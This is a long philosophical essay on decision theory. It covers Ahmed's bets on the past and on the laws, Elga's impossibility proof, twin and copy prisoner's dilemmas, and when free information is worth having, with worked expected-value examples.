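Suppose, using invented numbers, that the men were brave in 90% of the years when the chief danced for six days and in 30% of the years when he stopped after four. Bravery is worth 100 to him, and dancing for the last two days reduces the value of the outcome by 10. Without news, EDT values continuing at 90 − 10 = 80 and stopping at 30, so it recommends continuing. Then a runner arrives on the fourth evening and reports that the men were cowardly. If such reports are right 99.9% of the time whether or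 not the chief continues, the probability of bravery is about 0.9% if he continues and 0.04% if he stops. Continuing is then worth about −9 and stopping about 0, so EDT recommends stopping. CDT makes the same recommendations as EDT, with or without the report, if the chief believes that the dance causes bravery. If he thinks it is only a sign of bravery, CDT recommends stopping after four days even without a report.

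The runner has reduced the dance's apparent influence over the past from 60 percentage points to less than one, though he has not made such influence impossible. To restore the larger effect, the chief would have to believe that the runner's reliability depends on the dance, which means giving up the third belief. The father never reaches this point, because Dummett has him stop praying once he is convinced that the list of survivors is correct. His prayer therefore does not interfere with the ordinary ways of finding out about the past.

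Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is no more problematic than bringing about the future, but denies that we have to restrict what the agent knows. His denial is easier to accept when the report is good. A chief who hears that the men were brave could still think that they were brave because he was going to finish the dance, but after a reliable report that they were cowardly, he can't bring about their bravery by dancing.

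### A bet on the distant past

If determinism is true, there is a similar correlation without prayer, magic or backward causation. Suppose the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Then whether someone raises her hand now is perfectly correlated with some fact about the distant past. She can still deliberate about whether to raise it, and in practice she cannot look up that fact beforehand.

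In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed (2010) turned this correlation into a decision problem, which he calls "Betting on the Past" in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). An agent must bet on a proposition P, either raising her hand to take Bet 1 or lowering it to take Bet 2. P is true if the world was already in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
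|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. If p is her probability for P, the expected value in CDT is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 for Bet 1 and p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 for Bet 2. The same p applies to both bets because she cannot affect the distant past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she is certain of determinism, she knows that P is false if she takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2. Everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

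Ahmed argues that it is fair to include the $10 prize and the $10 loss, even though determinism excludes both, because CDT itself gives them weight. CDT evaluates Bet 1 partly by what would happen if she took it in a world whose past led to Bet 2, even though she is certain that the actual world is not like that.

Ahmed thinks this case is a better argument against CDT than Newcomb's problem. Many thoughtful people defend two-boxing even against an infallible predictor, whereas everyone he asked about this case, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them insisted that CDT must somehow recommend it. The case also requires only an agent who believes in determinism and still regards herself as free, rather than a far-fetched predictor.

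It doesn't require strict determinism either. In a variant, the laws make it only 80% likely that the past matches her choice. Bet 1 now pays $3 or loses $1, and Bet 2 pays $1 or loses $3. CDT still recommends Bet 1, although its average result is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, against +$0.20 for Bet 2. But this variant is harder to distinguish from Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, so a committed two-boxer has less reason to share Ahmed's verdict.

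In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), Schwarz doubts the verdict even in the original case, objecting that the wording makes Bet 2 look better than it should. If P means that the past *causes* her to lower her hand, then P implies that she lowers it, so she can make P false by raising it. CDT then recommends Bet 2 as well. It also recommends Bet 2 if the bookmaker settles the bets by watching her hand, because the payoff then depends on her act and not on the past.

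Ahmed's more careful version avoids the word "cause." P concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, which together with the actual laws determines that she lowers her hand. Schwarz thinks this wording is still ambiguous, and that P should simply describe the ancient state of the world. P then works like a prediction made long ago, and he leans weakly towards raising the hand, as a two-boxer would take both boxes.

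### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's second case troubles Schwarz more. An agent has strong evidence for D, a system of deterministic laws. She can raise her hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny it, and she cares only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods. It seems obvious that she should affirm D.

CDT can give the opposite answer if it relies on David Lewis's account of what would have happened if she had acted differently. On that account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle," a local violation of the actual laws, would have produced the other choice. Suppose she is 90% confident of D and equally likely to affirm or deny it, whether or not it is true. There are three possibilities:

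- D is true and she is going to affirm it (45%). If she had denied it instead, a miracle would have made D false, so either answer would be correct if she gave it.
- D is true and she is going to deny it (45%). If she had affirmed it instead, a miracle would have made D false, so neither answer would be correct.
- D is false (10%). Assuming that it would stay false whatever she did, only denying it would be correct.

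Affirming D therefore has an expected value of 0.45, and denying it has an expected value of 0.55. Under CDT, she should deny a theory of which she is 90% confident. With these assumptions, the gap between the two values always equals her probability that D is false.

In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz traces the problem to what CDT holds fixed. The agent can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT seems to require that we hold both fixed. But under determinism, the past and the laws together entail what she does, so we can't hold both fixed while varying her choice.

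One response follows Cian Dorr's view of what would have happened if she had acted differently, which holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. CDT then recommends affirming D, and also taking Bet 2 in the bet on the past. Schwarz objects that the ancient state of the world would not obtain *because* she lowered her hand, so it is hard to see why this dependence should count in favor of lowering it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also blame the standard account of what would have happened if she had acted differently. One of their two proposals adds impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same but she acts differently.

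### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that the difficulty extends beyond Lewis's account. His result applies to any theory that evaluates an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs the act. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are all such theories.

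Elga pairs the bet on the laws with a case he calls "Newcomb on the past." Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. Keeping it down earns T whatever happened in 1900, so it corresponds to two-boxing.

Write P_up for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_down for those on the supposition that she does not. To affirm D in the first case, she needs

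P_up(D) > P_down(not-D).

To keep her hand down in the second case, she needs M × P_up(H) < M × P_down(H) + T. If this is to hold however small T is compared with M, then

P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H).

Determinism adds two constraints. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H). If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false, so P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D). Together these give

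P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D),

which contradicts the first requirement. No theory of this kind can both affirm D and take the small prize in every such case.

Elga, who favors CDT, sees three ways out. A causal theorist can refuse to affirm D, give up two-boxing when the prize depends on the past, or abandon this way of evaluating acts. One version of the third option would hold the laws fixed in the first case and the past fixed in the second, but it would also need to specify which to hold fixed in a decision that combined the two. Elga finds each option defensible and wishes he did not have to choose.

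In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that the proof assumes the agent starts from the same probabilities in both cases. Fusco treats the laws as an extremely accurate predictor of the agent's choice. As the agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will perform one of the acts, and this changes her beliefs about what the laws and the past predicted. If she leans towards raising her hand, she should become more confident of H, and if she leans towards keeping it down, she should become less confident of H. The two cases pull her in opposite directions, so she may have different probabilities in each by the time she chooses, and Elga's inequalities then no longer form a single chain.

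Fusco's reply draws on an established version of CDT in which agents revise their probabilities as they deliberate. Such revision would not by itself help the version of CDT that relies on miracles. In that version, the expected utility of denying D still exceeds that of affirming it by the probability that D is false, however confident the agent becomes that she will affirm D.

### Does it matter whether the act is determined?

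In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives up two-boxing in some cases to keep the intuitive answers to Ahmed's cases. He calls everything the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, the "unaffected facts," and says an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of them. In the bet on the past, raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

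So she should use EDT when she assumes that the unaffected facts determine her act, and CDT when she assumes that they don't. If she is unsure, she averages the two results. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 if she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 if she is certain that they don't.

Kment does not always agree with Ahmed about the laws. In one of his cases, there is a 60% chance that D is true and determines that the agent denies it, a 10% chance that D is true and determines that she affirms it, and a 30% chance that D is false and her act is undetermined. To evaluate affirming D, she sets aside the 60%, which leaves D with a probability of 10/40, or one quarter. To evaluate denying it, she sets aside the 10%, which leaves not-D with a probability of 30/90, or one third. Kment accepts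 that she should therefore deny D, although she is 70% confident that it is true.

James Joyce, by contrast, argues that someone whose act is already determined is not really facing a choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it isn't determined. Kment objects with an example in which someone bets on whether determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone who is nearly sure of determinism should bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

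Kment's own theory has an awkward discontinuity. Suppose the agent comes to think that the unaffected facts make one of the two choices 99% likely, then 99.99% likely, and so on. The theory ranks two-boxing slightly higher until she is certain that her choice is determined, at which point it ranks one-boxing far higher. Kment replies that the jump reflects a real change in what she is assuming. While both acts remain possible, she gains no new information by learning that one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts, but under determinism she can infer from this that she will one-box.

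With the stakes in Newcomb's problem, a slight suspicion of determinism is enough to change the advice of Kment's theory. Let q be the agent's probability that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and suppose she thinks either choice equally likely whether or not they do. When she evaluates each act, she sets aside the half of the determined cases that exclude it, so the remaining determined cases get a weight of q / (2 − q). The theory then recommends one-boxing once q exceeds about 0.2%, so a two-boxer who adopted it would have to be almost certain that her choice was undetermined to keep taking both boxes.

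## Identical copies writing on whiteboards out of each other's reach

Ahmed's bets tie an agent's choice to an ancient state of the world that she has no practical way to look up. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead ties it to what someone else is doing in a distant room. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for herself. The authorities make a perfect copy of her, move it far away, and give both the same inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each must either send the other $1,000,000 ("cooperate") or take $1,000 for herself ("defect"). They are too far apart for a signal from one to reach the other before both have chosen.

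| The agent's winnings | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she starts out 99% confident that the copy will defect. CDT uses that figure for both options:

U(cooperate) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

U(defect) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

Under CDT, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, however confident the agent is that the other copy will cooperate. But the two copies can't choose differently, so EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. FDT and UDT agree with EDT, because the same procedure runs on the same observations in both rooms.

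Carlsmith objects that the $10,000 is wrong, since an agent who cooperates should expect a million. A causal theorist can answer that the figure is for comparing two acts against the same background, not for forecasting the payoff. On this view, defecting comes out ahead by the same amount whatever the background.

The whiteboards make the link between the copies vivid. If the agent wants a sentence to appear on the copy's board, she only has to write it on her own. If someone offered her ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she could not win it with any trick she could think of. The link also holds between copies run at different times. If the copies were made on Monday and she chooses on Friday, she could then take out a third copy, sealed away since Monday, run it on the same inputs, and watch it do what she has just done.

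Carlsmith thinks this case is stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem is. There is no predictor who might be rewarding irrational people. Uncertainty about who she is changed CDT's advice in Neal's simulation case, but it doesn't here, because each copy cares only about her own winnings and, according to CDT, defecting earns her $1,000 more whichever copy she is.

### Lewis's replicas and Hofstadter's envelopes

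The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used the same sums of money to argue that such a dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. A good way to predict someone is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and see what it does, and in a prisoner's dilemma the other player is the replica. Lewis added that the "prediction" could happen before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice can't affect it. For him, then, choosing when the other whiteboard is light-years away is the same problem as choosing when the box was filled yesterday.

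Carlsmith calls it crazy to defect against a perfect copy, but Lewis had already accepted that defecting is rational however alike the two players are and however certain they are of deciding alike. His reason was that each player is better off than she would have been if she had cooperated. So the case may make CDT's verdict harder to accept, but it doesn't show that CDT contradicts itself.

The opposing argument also predates Carlsmith. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints a 1983 column in which he asked twenty friends to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each against all the others. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He argued that if reasoning determines an answer, it determines the same answer for every rational player, so each should consider which choice would be better if everyone made it. He called players "superrational" if they reason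 this way and count on the others to do the same.

Hofstadter held that this applies even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. He compared their answers to pupils' answers to 507 divided by 13. A pupil who has written 49 checks her work and corrects it to 39. Her correction changes what she believes her classmates wrote, but not what is in their envelopes. He therefore thought the word "choice" was misleading, because she works out the answer rather than picking it.

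The comparison with arithmetic doesn't show that the players should cooperate. The answer to the sum is 39 whether or not the pupils' answers match, but Hofstadter's players are supposed to cooperate *because* their answers will match. Lewis could agree that the same answer is rational for everyone and say that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter's argument works only if each player may treat "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects" as the two available options and choose the better one.

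His friends did not behave superrationally. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six cooperated for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international magazine as a defector. Yet some players' choices were good evidence of what the others would do. The first seven replies reported split five to two for defection, and scaling that up to twenty gives almost exactly the final result.

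### Who controls the second whiteboard

Carlsmith describes the copy as the agent's puppet, then adds that the agent is equally the copy's puppet, and that it would be more accurate to call neither a puppet. Control in the ordinary sense runs one way, as when a driver controls a car. A critic can argue that the copy's program and inputs fully explain what it writes, so the agent's writing is reliable evidence of what the copy writes but does not control it.

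The philosopher John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a perfectly symmetric, deterministic universe in which he has a double. When he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double's stone kills another. He does not cause the second death, but he can ensure it, in the sense that if he were to throw, his double would too. He calls this "quasi-causation", allows that it is reciprocal, and argues that it is as good as causation for getting a distant bird killed.

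Leslie argues that one agent can quasi-cause another's *behavior* if similar causes in each produce it, but cannot quasi-cause those causes. For example, if a gene led people both to smoke and to develop a disease, smoking would not quasi-cause one's identical twin to have the gene or the disease. Carlsmith goes further, arguing that if only one of an agent's possible acts is compatible with her state on Monday and the rules that govern her, and she is free to choose between the acts, then she is in some sense free to choose what that past was like.

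Certainty alone can't justify stopping where Leslie does, because the agent can infer what her state on Monday would lead to just as surely as she can infer what is on the other board. Under FDT, the reason to stop there is that the copy's act is an output of the computation the two share, while the state on Monday is an input to it, and setting an output doesn't change the inputs.

Nate Soares, who introduced FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks most of the apparent magic comes from using "you" for a single body. If two rooms contain the same mind with the same experiences, there is no further fact about which of them is really the agent. Her act happens in both rooms. Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller procedure that settles a simple choice. Two people on opposite sides of a room may do the same short calculation and make the same move in a game, but the calculation determines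 both moves without either person controlling the other. We can tell because their actions would differ if the task were to draw a picture that makes a child laugh, which would depend on everything else about them.

On this view, the agent's decision procedure controls what happens after each place and time it runs, and some of those runs may be earlier than hers. It controls nothing before its first run, and the agent herself does not control anything in the past. Carlsmith found this coherent and suspected that the remaining disagreement was about how to talk. He said that if a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran his decision procedure, he would still feel that he was controlling something else, very far away.

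The agent cooperates on both accounts, so the whiteboard case gives no reason to prefer one over the other. They differ over the distant past. On Soares's account, she can't influence a state of the world that existed before anything ran her procedure, while Carlsmith's argument from determinism has no such limit.

### A program with only one possible output

Carlsmith says it is impossible for one copy to cooperate while the other defects. But if the program is going to defect, it is just as impossible for both to cooperate. Someone who visits the copies after they have defected can derive "if you had cooperated, your copy would have too" from the set-up. She can also derive "if you had cooperated, your copy would still have defected", because anything follows from a contradiction.

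EDT can answer this easily because the agent doesn't know, while deliberating, what her program will do. She can give some probability to each uniform outcome and none to the mixed ones. A chess program compares moves in the same way, although its code already determines which one it will play. FDT needs more than the agent's ignorance, because it must also make sense of supposing that the program gives a different output. That problem is discussed under the case of the two open boxes.

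Saying that a fixed program *should* cooperate could mean that its programmer should have written it to cooperate. If the same code has to run in both rooms, even a programmer who cares about only one copy does better by writing "cooperate", which yields $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. This is also the right choice under CDT, since her code causes both acts. As with Sjölander's policymaker, the theories agree on what the person who sets the rule should do, but disagree on what the agent following it should do.

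### Copies that are not quite alike

Carlsmith does not think the copies have to be perfect. The copying process might introduce small errors, one copy might wear a blue hat and the other a red one, or the rooms might contain some randomness. If the agent can toss a real coin and write down the results, the boards will soon differ, but her choice of button may still be good evidence of the copy's choice.

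Let d be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent does, minus the probability that it cooperates given that she defects. According to EDT, cooperating is better by 1,000,000d − 1,000, so EDT recommends it whenever d is above 0.001. This is equivalent to the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem. Leslie lowers the threshold further by supposing that defecting adds only one minute of freedom to a possible million, so a reliability just above 50.00005% is enough.

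The intuition that she controls the copy fades much sooner than this. In the perfect case, she could act on any whim and the copy would do the same. With even small psychological differences, the two would start to act differently as soon as they tried this. Carlsmith admits that this weakens the intuitive case, but argues that what counts is how well the two match when real money is at stake.

FDT may be less robust than EDT here. Real agents only approximate an ideal decision procedure, and two approximations are different algorithms, so setting the output of one need not set the output of the other. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kollin, 2022) argues that the usual form of FDT therefore can't guarantee cooperation between realistic twins. Kollin prefers a version that treats the agent's own output as evidence about the outputs of similar algorithms, which brings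 FDT closer to EDT.

Copies can also share a tendency instead of a fixed act. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a forum post about a language model, describes two copies of a model that have the same probability p of cooperating but choose independently. A copy that cooperates loses one point and the other copy gains two, so each can expect 2p − p = p points, and the best shared tendency is to cooperate every time. But EDT does not always recommend cooperating. If the agent knows p exactly, her own act is no evidence about what the copy will do. If she thinks every value of p equally likely, the copy cooperates with probability 2/3 given that she does and 1/3 given that she doesn't. That difference is worth two thirds of a point, less than the one point she loses by cooperating. With Carlsmith's payoffs, the same difference would be worth about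 $333,000 and cooperating would cost $1,000, so EDT would recommend cooperating.

### A light that says the copy has chosen

Suppose a light comes on in the agent's room to show that the copy has already chosen. For Lewis this changes nothing, because the timing never mattered. For EDT it matters indirectly, because the copy saw no such light, and this difference in input is more likely to affect their reasoning than a difference in hat color. Some people who see the light will conclude that they can't affect the copy's choice, and will defect.

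EDT's recommendation depends on whether cooperating after seeing the light is still evidence that the copy cooperated without seeing it. Suppose the agent thinks that the two of them reason alike despite the light with probability s, and that otherwise her choice is no evidence about the copy's. If she is equally likely to cooperate whether or not they reason alike, then d equals s, and cooperating breaks even when s is one in a thousand.

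A display that shows *what* the copy chose has a much larger effect. Suppose it shows that the copy cooperated. The agent's probability that the copy cooperated is now 1 whatever she does, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking the extra $1,000. She can do so without contradiction because the copy did not see a display of her choice. If the copy had seen a display showing that she cooperated, then either she would cooperate or some part of the story would be false.

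UDT still has her cooperate after seeing the display if, by her prior, she was equally likely to be the copy who chooses first or the copy who sees the other's choice. If the copies cooperate in both roles, each earns $1,000,000. If they cooperate when choosing first but defect after seeing cooperation, she earns nothing as the first copy and $1,001,000 as the second, an average of $500,500. The second copy therefore gives up $1,000 that she could take without affecting anything she has seen.

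### A thousand agents with serial numbers

Identical copies can also benefit from observing different things. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), describes 1,000 deterministic agents who use the same decision procedure, can't communicate and care only about their own money. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, and the volunteers get nothing back.

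If all the agents have the same observations, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none of them do and they gain nothing. All the theories recommend not volunteering. If the agents had access to randomness, the best shared policy would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which would earn each agent about $992,000 on average.

In a variant of the case, each agent sees her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. The number doesn't affect the payoffs, but it lets the agents act differently without randomness. CDT and EDT still recommend not volunteering, because an agent who knows she is number 7 would gain nothing and lose $1 by volunteering. So all 1,000 agents get nothing.

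FDT's advice depends on how we state it. In the formula given earlier, the agent sets the output of her procedure for her own observation, so number 7 and number 8 set different variables. In that case, loops thinks, but isn't sure, that nobody would volunteer. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that first finds the best policy and then acts on it. One of the best policies is "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about $999,000 to an agent who doesn't yet know her number. Another 999 policies, each with a different sole volunteer, are exactly as good.

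FDT doesn't specify how to choose among these 1,000 policies. The agents succeed only because they share a deterministic procedure, including its arbitrary rule for breaking ties. If their rules differed, so that number 1's rule selected number 2 and everyone else's selected number 1, nobody would volunteer. A commenter on the post doubts that a good decision theory should be able to favor one option for no reason, and asks whether it should choose at random instead. That would cost the agents about $7,000 each on average.

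The designated volunteer has seen her number and knows that she will lose $1 and get nothing. As in counterfactual mugging, she pays because the policy was a good one before she looked. An agent who already knew her number and knew that the tie-break would go against her would have no selfish reason to adopt FDT.

### Prison guards and distant strangers

Almost nobody meets a perfect copy of themselves, but everyone shares some of their psychology with other people. Leslie thought this gives people a reason to vote even when one vote won't decide the election. A person who votes may ensure, without causing it, that hundreds of similar people vote too. Leslie conceded that some of them will vote for the other party.

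Carlsmith applies the idea to the past with the example of someone reading about prison camps in the First World War. The description is grim but leaves a lot out, and she hopes the guards were as kind as the evidence so far allows. She and the guards are all human, with similar genes and perhaps vaguely similar ways of making decisions, so her own kindness may be weak evidence of theirs. Does that give her a reason to be kinder to the people around her?

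Suppose there were 10,000 guards, and her being kind today raises the probability that any given guard was kind by one in a million. She should then expect 0.01 more kind guards if she is kind than if she isn't. This applies only to what she has not yet read. Once she reads a reliable report that the guards starved their prisoners, EDT gives her no reason to try to improve on that.

Even the one-in-a-million figure may be too high, because the reader knows her own motives. If she is being kind because of an argument about correlation, her kindness is little evidence about guards who had never heard the argument. Carlsmith makes a similar point about voting, which he credits to the researcher Abram Demski: the more someone's choice is shaped by unusual decision theory, the less it correlates with the choices of people who think in ordinary ways. Other critics would reject the reasoning even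 if the correlation were strong, because they think trying to improve the past is absurd. Lewis makes this complaint about managing the news, and evidence about the guards' psychology would not answer it.

The most ambitious extension is to agents too far away ever to interact with us. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld proposed that if the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason about such problems the way we do. If we give some weight to their values here, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours where they are. The correlation with each agent could be tiny and still matter if there are enough of them. For example, if there are a trillion such agents, and the probability that each one cooperates is one in a billion higher if we cooperate, then the expected number who cooperate is a thousand higher if we do.

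This sum depends on the small chances being at least partly independent. If there is a single small chance that we are correlated with all of them, and otherwise we are correlated with none, their large number doesn't make it more likely that we are correlated with any, and the proposal offers only a small chance of a huge benefit. The same worry applies to the argument that someone who mostly believes CDT should act on EDT because so much more is at stake if EDT is right. Defenders reply that neither a large universe nor a non-causal decision theory is especially improbable.

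We also don't know what cooperating would involve. The two copies had the same pair of buttons, but distant civilizations have different options, and we don't know what they value. Some of them may already know enough about us to treat our conduct as settled, as the agent did when she saw the copy's choice on the display. Carlsmith takes the possibility of such influence seriously, but strongly suspects that anyone who acts on it with our present understanding will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory turns out to be right.

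## A newspaper printed but not yet read

Unlike someone reading about the prison camps, who can't look up how each guard behaved, a voter on the morning after an election can usually find the result in the newspaper on her doorstep. Suppose she went to bed thinking it 70% likely that her candidate had lost, and has heard nothing since. The polls have closed, so she can no longer affect the result. But she could do something about the newspaper now, or could have done something overnight before it was printed.

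| Act | Effect on the report | Effect on events | Her probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the paper unread | None | None | 70% |
| Write a false headline over the real one | Changes her own copy | None | 70% |
| Bribe the editor, before printing, to announce a victory | Changes every copy | None on the election | 70%, even after reading it |
| Lead a march through the city before printing | Adds a story about the march | A march takes place, but the election result stays the same | 70% until she reads the election story |

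Let a victory be worth 100 to her and a defeat 0. CDT gives her no reason to leave the paper unread or to write on it, because neither act causes a victory. EDT would favor these acts if they made a victory more probable, but they don't, because she knows why the headline is missing or false. She would have written "victory" whoever had won, so the probability of seeing that word is 1 either way, and her probability of a loss is still

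(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7.

On both theories, the result is therefore worth 30 whichever of the two things she does. The same calculation applies to the bribe. She won't believe the headline, though other readers may.

Her refusal to read could be evidence about the news if it had a cause she hadn't noticed. If she tends to avoid the paper after half-hearing gloomy voices next door, refusing is a sign of defeat, and under EDT that is a reason to read.

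### What she can expect from reading

Now suppose nobody has bribed anyone, and the paper reports the right winner 95% of the time, whoever won. The probability of a headline announcing defeat is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. That headline would raise her probability of a loss to 0.665 / 0.68, or 97.8%. A headline announcing victory has a probability of 0.32 and would lower it to 0.035 / 0.32, or 10.9%. Before she reads, her expected probability of a loss is

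0.68 × 0.978 + 0.32 × 0.109 = 0.70.

This holds for any source of information, since the average of P(loss | E), weighted by the probability of each possible report E, equals P(loss). She can expect the paper to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. So leaving it unread doesn't protect her from any predictable increase in pessimism.

People put off reading bad news, sometimes for a good reason. If news of defeat would lower the value of her breakfast by 5 and news of victory would raise it by 5, then reading at the table has an expected value of 0.32 × 5 − 0.68 × 5 = −1.8. Under both theories, she should eat first because the news would probably spoil her breakfast, not because waiting could affect the election.

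The bribe and the march influence the report by ordinary causation, because they come before it. The value of that influence depends on the report's effects. Suppose a bookmaker will pay her $100 if the front page announces a victory. A bribe raises the value of the bet from $32 to $100, so under both theories it is worth $68, minus what the editor charges. If the bookmaker instead pays according to the official count, the bribe is worth nothing. Similarly, coverage of the march has value if it brings people to the next one.

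Once the newspaper is printed, the mayor can't cause its contents to change. Her later acts can at most be evidence of what was printed, as when a reporter has based a story on a forecast of what she will do.

### Why free information is usually worth having

Reading can also help her make decisions. Suppose a friend offers her an even-money bet of $100 that her candidate won. If she has to decide before reading, she should decline, since betting has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −$40. If she reads first, she can bet only when the headline announces a victory. The chance of a correct victory headline is 28.5% and the chance of a wrong one is 3.5%, so this plan has an expected value of 28.50 − 3.50 = $25.

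The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value under certain assumptions. Let the E's be the possible reports, and write U(A | E) for the expected utility of act A after learning E. Deciding without reading means choosing one act for every report, while reading first means choosing the best act for each:

max over A of Σ P(E) × U(A | E) ≤ Σ P(E) × [max over A of U(A | E)].

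In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that wants to maximize total income does at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each state as by choosing one system for the whole country.

The proof assumes that the agent loses nothing, money or otherwise, by getting the information. Reading a plot summary before a crime novel may cost no money, but it spoils the novel. The proof also assumes that the agent will update and choose rationally afterwards, and that what she observes is one of a set of mutually exclusive reports. Ahmed and Salow question this last assumption with an unmarked clock that has one hand, which can point in 60 directions. At a glance, the agent can tell the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three candidates are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that it is even. If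 it is at an even position, she becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. A 60-cent bet that pays $1 if she is right now looks attractive to her, but she always loses it. If she can foresee this, she should decide without looking.

They defend a weaker principle than Good's, that an agent should make her act *depend on* the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. For instance, she could let a machine place her bet based on its exact reading of the clock. Finding out the answer herself is good advice only when it is a way to make her act depend on that answer.

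### When the decision to look is evidence

Good's inequality uses the same probabilities P(E) on both sides, so it assumes that the reports are just as likely whether or not the agent looks. This is true of the election, because the voter's decision to read is not evidence about who won. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where acts may alter the probabilities of the states.

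For EDT, it also fails when looking is only evidence about what the agent would see. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the agent in Newcomb's problem a chance to look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor knew she would get this offer and took her response into account. Once she has looked, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever she saw. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of agents, whether or not they look. EDT then gives the same expected payoffs as in the original problem, $11,000 for looking and taking both boxes and $990,000 for taking one box without looking.

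EDT therefore turns down the free look, and would even pay up to $979,000 to avoid it. In Schwarz's terms, the condition that fails is

P(E | don't look & A) = P(E | look), for every act A and report E.

Here the probability of a full box is 0.99 if she takes one box without looking and 0.01 if she looks.

CDT, like EDT, can recommend refusing free information. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes an agent would pick with no hint about where the money is, and puts $1 in that box. Someone then hands the agent a folded note that identifies the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. If the agent ignores the note, she can expect to get the dollar, because the psychologist has predicted her pick. If she reads it, she will follow it and have only a 90% chance. CDT therefore recommends leaving the note folded.

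### Lewis's ostrich

Lewis charged that EDT recommends managing the news, and said that it "commends the ostrich as rational". The newspaper case doesn't support the ostrich remark because, according to EDT, leaving the paper unread has no benefit. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it.

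They give two reasons. First, philosophers still disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem, so EDT's answer is not an obvious mistake. Second, other theories recommend one-boxing without treating the act as news. FDT's formula has the same structure as CDT's, but it holds fixed whatever the agent's *decision procedure* doesn't influence, while CDT's holds fixed whatever her bodily act doesn't influence. A causal theorist can object that FDT uses the wrong hypothetical situations, but not that it chooses an act for the evidence it provides. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommends taking one box, because the agent would have wanted to bind herself to do so before any prediction was made.

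They also don't rest their case on the agent who pays not to look into the box. She expects that if she looked, she would take both boxes, which now seems to her a mistake. She would rather commit to taking one, and not looking is the closest she can get to that. A better test would be a case in which no later decision depends on the information.

### Paying to see more red lights

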